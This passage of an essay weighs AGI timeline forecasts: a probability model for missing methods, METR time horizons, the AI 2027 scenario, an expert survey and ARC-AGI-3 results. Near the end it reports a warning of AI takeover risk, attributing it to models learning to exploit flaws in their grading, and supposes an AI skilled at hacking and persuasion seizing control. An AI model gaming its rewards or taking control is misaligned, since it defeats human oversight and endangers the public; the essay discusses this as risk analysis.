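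Physicists disagreed about the nuclear chain reaction too. In 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". After the discovery of fission in late 1938, Leo Szilard took a chain reaction seriously, while Enrico Fermi thought it only a remote possibility. But both knew they had to measure how many neutrons each fission releases, because a reaction can sustain itself only if those neutrons cause, on average, at least one more fission. Experiments in 1939 found more than one neutron per fission, and Fermi's team had a working reactor by the end of 1942. For part of that time there was a credible path even though experts disagreed about whether it would work, because they could say what would settle the question.

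Neural networks took much longer to gain acceptance. The Perceptron, an early network from the 1950s, had raised hopes of human-level machine intelligence, but by the 1980s the field had decided that such networks were a dead end, according to MIT Technology Review. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues blame this partly on gatekeeping against unpopular research, and cite an argument that parallel computing hardware was the key to the revival in the 2010s. In 2012, a neural network got about 15% of the images wrong in a leading recognition contest, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Its basic training method had been widely known since the 1980s, and the approach most experts had rejected mainly needed more data and faster computers.

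Agreement can be just as misleading. While neural networks were out of favour, companies invested in expert systems, which follow rules that people write, but the boom collapsed.

In some fields, disagreement has also lasted for decades without a breakthrough to end it. Physicists have backed rival ways of producing fusion power since the middle of the last century, including several shapes of magnetic field and lasers that crush pellets of fuel, but no fusion plant sells electricity yet. Scientists have had competing theories of the origin of life for about a hundred years.

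Picking more cases won't settle the matter, because what counts is how often experts disagree before successes compared with how often they disagree before failures. Suppose historians listed 100 ambitious goals without knowing the outcomes, and it turned out that people had reached 20 of them within 20 years. Here are two invented possibilities:

| Successes with disagreement | Failures with disagreement | Chance of success, given disagreement |
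|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 16 ÷ 88 = 18% |
| 4 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 4 ÷ 76 = 5% |

In the top row, learning that experts disagree lowers the chance of success only from 20% to 18%. In the bottom row, the chance falls to 5%, which would support the pessimists. Nobody has a list like this. We remember Newcomb and Rutherford because events proved them wrong, but we have mostly forgotten the people who doubted inventions that failed.

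The AI Impacts list of arguments dates from 2019, before anyone knew how far language models would get, so somebody could check which of the supposed limits have since disappeared. That would test the critics' record in this field, which is more relevant than their predecessors' record on aeroplanes.

### What the speakers have to gain

Fortune points out that predictions of near-term AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars companies are spending on computing. The AI Now Institute argues in *The AGI Mythology* that the promise of AGI also skews many public debates about the technology. These are good reasons to discount confident statements from people raising money for larger models.

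Their critics have interests too. LeCun, Sutton, Chollet and Sutskever all run organisations that would be hard to justify if scaling present methods were enough. Academics made up most of AAAI's sample. Few can afford to train frontier models, so they have more to contribute if the field still needs new ideas. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study, works at IBM, which isn't among the companies competing to build the largest models. She says in IBM's *Beyond big models* that models need to "truly understand, not just predict".

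Some researchers' remarks deserve a bit more weight because they don't simply serve the speaker's employer. LeCun said that scaling up language models wouldn't be enough while he was still Meta's chief AI scientist and Meta was spending heavily on them. Hassabis runs one of the largest AI laboratories and thinks something is still missing. However, a research director also has reasons to say that more research is needed.

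The RAND report suggests testing whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train get better at tasks truly unlike their training data. Both sides expect ordinary benchmark scores to keep rising, so higher scores alone won't show which side is right. The companies that can afford such models also have the most to gain from a favourable result, which is a good reason for outsiders to write the test tasks and keep them private.

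## How timeline forecasts depend on the answer

Two people who doubt that present methods will lead to general AI can still give forecasts decades apart if one of them thinks researchers will soon find whatever is missing. Forecasters argue much more about whether a method is missing than about how long it would take to find.

### A model with three numbers

Suppose we want the chance, T, that general AI exists by the end of 2030:

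T = p × a + (1 − p) × [1 − (1 − h)³]

- p is the chance that present methods are enough.
- a is the chance that general AI arrives by the end of 2030 if they are.
- h is the yearly chance of finding the missing method if they aren't.

In the model, the last of the four years remaining after 2026 is for applying the new method, which leaves three years to search for it. The chance that the search fails in all three years is (1 − h)³, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that it succeeds in at least one.

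The numbers in this table are illustrative, with a fixed at 0.6:

| | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.01 | 14% | 31% | 49% |
| h = 0.08 | 30% | 41% | 52% |
| h = 0.3 | 65% | 63% | 61% |

Someone who thinks present methods will probably fail (p = 0.2) and that new ones are hard to find (h = 0.08) would forecast 30%. That forecast rises to 52% if the person comes to believe that present methods will probably work, or to 65% if they instead come to believe that new methods are easier to find (h = 0.3).

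In the bottom row, a higher p lowers the total only slightly. With h at 0.3, a missing method has a 66% chance of arriving in time, while present methods have a 60% chance if they work at all. In general, p affects the total only to the extent that one route is faster than the other.

Nobody can measure h, the chance of finding the method in a given year if it hasn't been found already, but we can infer values for it from people's other beliefs. Scott Alexander roughly estimates that ideas as big as the transformer come nine years apart, which gives an h of about 0.11, or a 30% chance of finding the method within three years. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research would use a higher h for later years. If h were 0.08 in 2027, 0.3 in 2028 and 0.6 in 2029, the chance of finding the method by the end of 2029 would be 74%.

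The one year reserved for applying the method is also a guess. If that stage took three years, researchers would have only 2027 to search for it, and the 65% in the table would fall to 36%.

### Computing power in place of ideas

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on "biological anchors", which was for some years the best-known attempt to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train such a system, and then when someone would be willing to pay for it.

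Cotra's anchors were quantities from biology. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in its first 32 years, and that many might be enough to train a machine. At the other extreme, the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their relatives performed very roughly 10^41 operations over the course of evolution. Most of her other estimates lay in between and were based on the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain.

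This approach has no h. Human learning evolved without anyone understanding it, so a developer who could afford 10^41 operations could in principle find the missing method by repeating evolution's search. Steady improvements in algorithms lower the price. In the model's terms, p is close to 1 and the argument is about a.

The lowest anchor already looks wrong for present methods. By outside estimates, OpenAI used more than 10^24 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, yet the model was far below human level. Cotra had given that anchor little weight, and in 2022 estimated a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040.

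Epoch AI's later Direct Approach used scaling laws instead of biology-based estimates. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the model's default settings gave a median date of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050. Epoch chose those settings mostly by extending historical trends and said they didn't represent its staff's overall view. Because the scaling laws come from present methods, this model also doesn't account for the possibility that a necessary method is missing.

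### What METR's time horizons measure

Since 2025, forecasters have relied heavily on a graph from METR. METR gives models software tasks and records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. For each model it fits a curve, which can be written like this:

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ H)^s]

- t is how long the task takes a skilled person.
- H is the model's time horizon. When t equals H, the chance of success is 50%.
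- s sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

If H is 27 hours and s is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person 6 hours and 45 minutes. METR also reports horizons at 80% success, which are always shorter than those at 50%.

The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had put the doubling time at about 197 days over the whole record and 131 days since 2023, equivalent to 3.6-fold and sevenfold growth a year.

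A working year is about 2,000 hours, just over six doublings from 27 hours. If growth continues at the November rate, public models would reach it in autumn 2028. At the slowest of the three rates, they would reach it in early 2030. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, said that growth of ten times a year suggested a median of three years to AGI. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing spending, but METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

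Errors in the horizons themselves barely affect such dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is little more than four months of progress at the current rate. The doubling time matters far more, and it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But it could also change if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, and outsiders don't have the data to check whether it did.

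Multiplying a task's length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may have exaggerated some of the earlier growth in time horizons, but it can't explain the growth since March 2025, because the best models were already past that easier range.

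A more damaging objection comes from data on real work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the horizons implied by METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR didn't measure the implied horizons directly, because Naam converted them from a general index of benchmark scores. Still, OpenAI reported that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, which also suggests a horizon of hours rather than days.

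If the ratio stayed at 33, it would delay the forecasts by only five doublings, or 18 months. But Naam argues that the ratio is growing. If so, progress on real work is slower than the forecasts assume, and the delay is longer for milestones forecast further in the future.

METR's time horizons don't settle whether models can learn quickly, because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who already have the skill. A court interpreter might need 27 hours to interpret a long trial, but learning the language took years. A model trained in advance on every kind of task in METR's suite could have a very long horizon without being able to learn a new kind. Long tasks do involve some learning, such as working out how an unfamiliar program fits together, so a rising horizon is weak evidence that models can learn more within one task, though the rise could also come from skills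 they already had.

The rapid growth may also be specific to work that software can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all mainly about programming and mathematics, and warned that progress in other areas might not have sped up. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

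### AI 2027 and its authors' new forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, explicitly addresses how the missing method might be found. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading company in early 2027 and most of the research soon afterwards. The automated researchers then find better algorithms, which narrow the gap in learning efficiency between machines and people. In this scenario, h is modest at first and becomes enormous within a year.

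Everything before that point depends on present methods getting good enough at AI research. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the group relied on METR's results for this, calling them "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had moved their forecasts to later dates by 2026, but in November they moved them earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they say a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

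Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped progress up by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

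They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their earlier model that match the factor of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

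The February date deserves the least weight. The observed speed-up was so unlikely under the model that the few runs matching it are extreme, and their later course may be extreme too. When the group also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

The other three forecasting methods extrapolate a trend, and none allows for the possibility that AI still lacks a necessary training method. This matters most for research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments. If good taste takes years of experience with slow and ambiguous results, current training may not supply it. In that case, the trend would flatten before AI reached the threshold. METR's result on AI-designed tests gives some reason to worry about this.

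The evidence from Anthropic is also hard to evaluate. The company redacted most of the material that METR found especially informative, and METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were between 1.3 and 3 times.

### The case that AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely

The writer on the Effective Altruism Forum puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. For that to hold, both parts of the model must be tiny. If a is 0.6, the first part alone exceeds the limit unless p is below 1 in 600, so the writer must be more than 99.8% sure that present methods aren't enough. That is a much stronger claim than the view of many researchers that scaling is unlikely to succeed.

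The second half depends on how the unsolved problems relate to one another. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* says AGI is as far away as the time it takes to solve each of its six problems. Suppose each has an 8% chance of being solved in any year. Counting from late 2025 and leaving a year to apply the results gives researchers six years, so each problem has a 39% chance of being solved in time. If the six are independent, the chance of solving all of them is 0.39^6, or about 0.4%. At 6% a year, it is about 0.1%, so the writer's figure isn't absurd.

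But if one discovery solved all six problems, an h of 0.08 would give a probability of 39% instead of 0.4%. The problems seem to overlap, since a system that learned well from a few examples would probably generalise better, and one that generalised better would be more reliable. The probability could be anywhere between these two figures, so there is little basis for a forecast below 0.1%.

The writer also argues that new ideas take time to apply. Even if somebody discovered a better paradigm soon, the writer thinks it would be extremely unlikely to develop into AGI within seven years. One reader replied that in 2018 almost nobody took large language models seriously, and seven years later they could pass nearly any written exam. The writer answered that a lot of progress in seven years isn't necessarily enough. That is true, but the writer's forecast requires near-certainty, and the example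 is a good reason to be less sure.

Others draw weaker conclusions from similar gaps. *Continual Learning* says AGI's arrival is impossible to predict because current systems can't learn continually. Of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, an analysis in AI Frontiers judges continual learning and visual processing to be the hardest left, but tractable. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, another forum post, suggests forecasting each missing ability separately. This would be useful if the forecaster also said how much the problems overlap.

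An event can be impossible to predict and still be near. Someone who has no idea whether h is 0.01 or 0.3, and so gives each an even chance, should average the two forecasts. With p at 0.2, the average is about 39% by the end of 2030, higher than the 30% for someone confident that h is 0.08.

### A median of 2050 and a warning about the next three years

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in June. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

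- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) in 2047. On the same assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

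News reports often leave out the assumption. Multiplying by 80% to account for it gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% only in the late 2050s. These results are approximate because the figures are medians of answers to separate questions.

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. The concern is that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for being helpful, and that they are learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

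The warning and the panel's forecast don't directly conflict, although the warning sounds about 20 years more urgent. A 20% risk of takeover would be very high, whereas a median date is when the chance reaches 50%. A takeover also doesn't require AI to beat professionals in every desk job at a reasonable price. An AI that was extremely good at hacking, persuasion and AI research might manage it even if it was poor at interior design. Conversely, AI could meet the panel's definition and stay under human control.

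Here are the forecasts side by side:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers alone are preferable to the best human ones alone | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | "High risk" by late 2029 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, June 2025 | AI learns on the job as well as a person in any white-collar role | Even odds by 2032 |
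| The forum writer | AI thinks, plans and learns as people do | Below 0.1% by the end of 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at limited cost | Median of 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

Christiano and the panel forecast different events, which explains much of the gap between their forecasts. Such differences explain very little of the gap between the panel and Lifland and colleagues. AI that can automate all white-collar work is nearly the same as the panel's AGI. Lifland and colleagues' definition is stricter in one way, since their AI has to beat top experts at virtually everything. Yet they give it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the panel's answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039, so the two groups disagree about how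 fast AI will improve.

The disagreement is partly about h. Lifland and colleagues expect the two events in their forecast to happen close together because automated researchers would quickly find whatever was still missing. Someone who doubts this could expect AI to do nearly all programming by 2028 but not expect the panel's milestone until 2050.

The panel also answered about six months earlier, and progress since then has been faster than it expected. The median expert thought AI would first complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. The longest tasks AI could complete with that reliability were 1.5 hours long when the survey opened and just over three hours long when it closed. If that length then doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's estimate for 50% reliability did, it passed eight hours in October 2026.

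Underestimates like this have been common. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. These results are a good reason to move forecasts of measurable abilities earlier. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because a forecaster could be wrong about every benchmark and still be right that AGI requires a method researchers don't yet have.

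### Testing both kinds of forecast on ARC-AGI-3

People who extrapolate from trends may overlook a necessary advance that the trends don't capture, while people who insist that an advance is missing may assume it must take a long time because nobody has described how to achieve it. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 shows both mistakes.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest AI time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, this looked too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from five for the model released two and a half months earlier. (METR had few tasks that long, so the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours.) In November, METR reported a time horizon of up to 27 hours. The tasks had changed, so the figures are only loosely comparable,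 but extrapolating from past time horizons seems to have predicted later ones well.

Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would have been a very poor guide to how well it learns in new environments. In the same month that Cotra wrote about that horizon, the model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. The test's harness probably explains part of the low score. Even so, a model that could do more than a day's skilled programming made hardly any progress in small games that most people work out within minutes.

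The pessimists made an equally clear mistake. In October 2025, the forum writer said that a model was sure to fail at a video game it had never seen. That was a fair description of models then and the following March. But the writer also didn't expect rapid improvement on tasks where a model has to act, because the internet has no collection of such tasks comparable to its text. The writer dismissed reinforcement learning as a substitute because it had failed in games with as many possible actions as StarCraft when it had no human examples to imitate. Thirteen months later, a model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Models that had already learned from text could get much of the practice they lacked through reinforcement learning, so developers hadn't needed such a large collection of recorded games.

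Progress can also speed up unexpectedly. OpenAI published how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predicted a fixed sample of its own code before any later training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forecast made in January by extending the earlier trend would have underestimated the later improvement by a wide margin. The faster fall doesn't show that the models learn from less data, since larger models and more text also reduce the error.

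The ARC-AGI-3 result is better evidence about p than about h, because the models succeeded with known methods. How much it should change p depends on how surprising the result was. Suppose somebody began 2026 with p at 0.2 and thought that such a jump had a 50% chance of happening within a year if present methods were enough for general AI, and a 20% chance if they weren't. Bayes' rule then gives:

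new p = (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.38

With h at 0.08, the chance of general AI by the end of 2030 rises from 30% to 37%. Someone who had thought the jump almost impossible without a new method should raise their estimate by much more.

The result is a weaker guide to h, even for people who had thought the games would need a new method. ARC-AGI-3 gave developers a public score to aim at and gave agents immediate feedback. Learning a job over several months offers neither advantage, and published tests of continual learning showed much less progress in 2026. It therefore makes sense to use a higher h for missing abilities that researchers can test quickly than for those that take months to observe.
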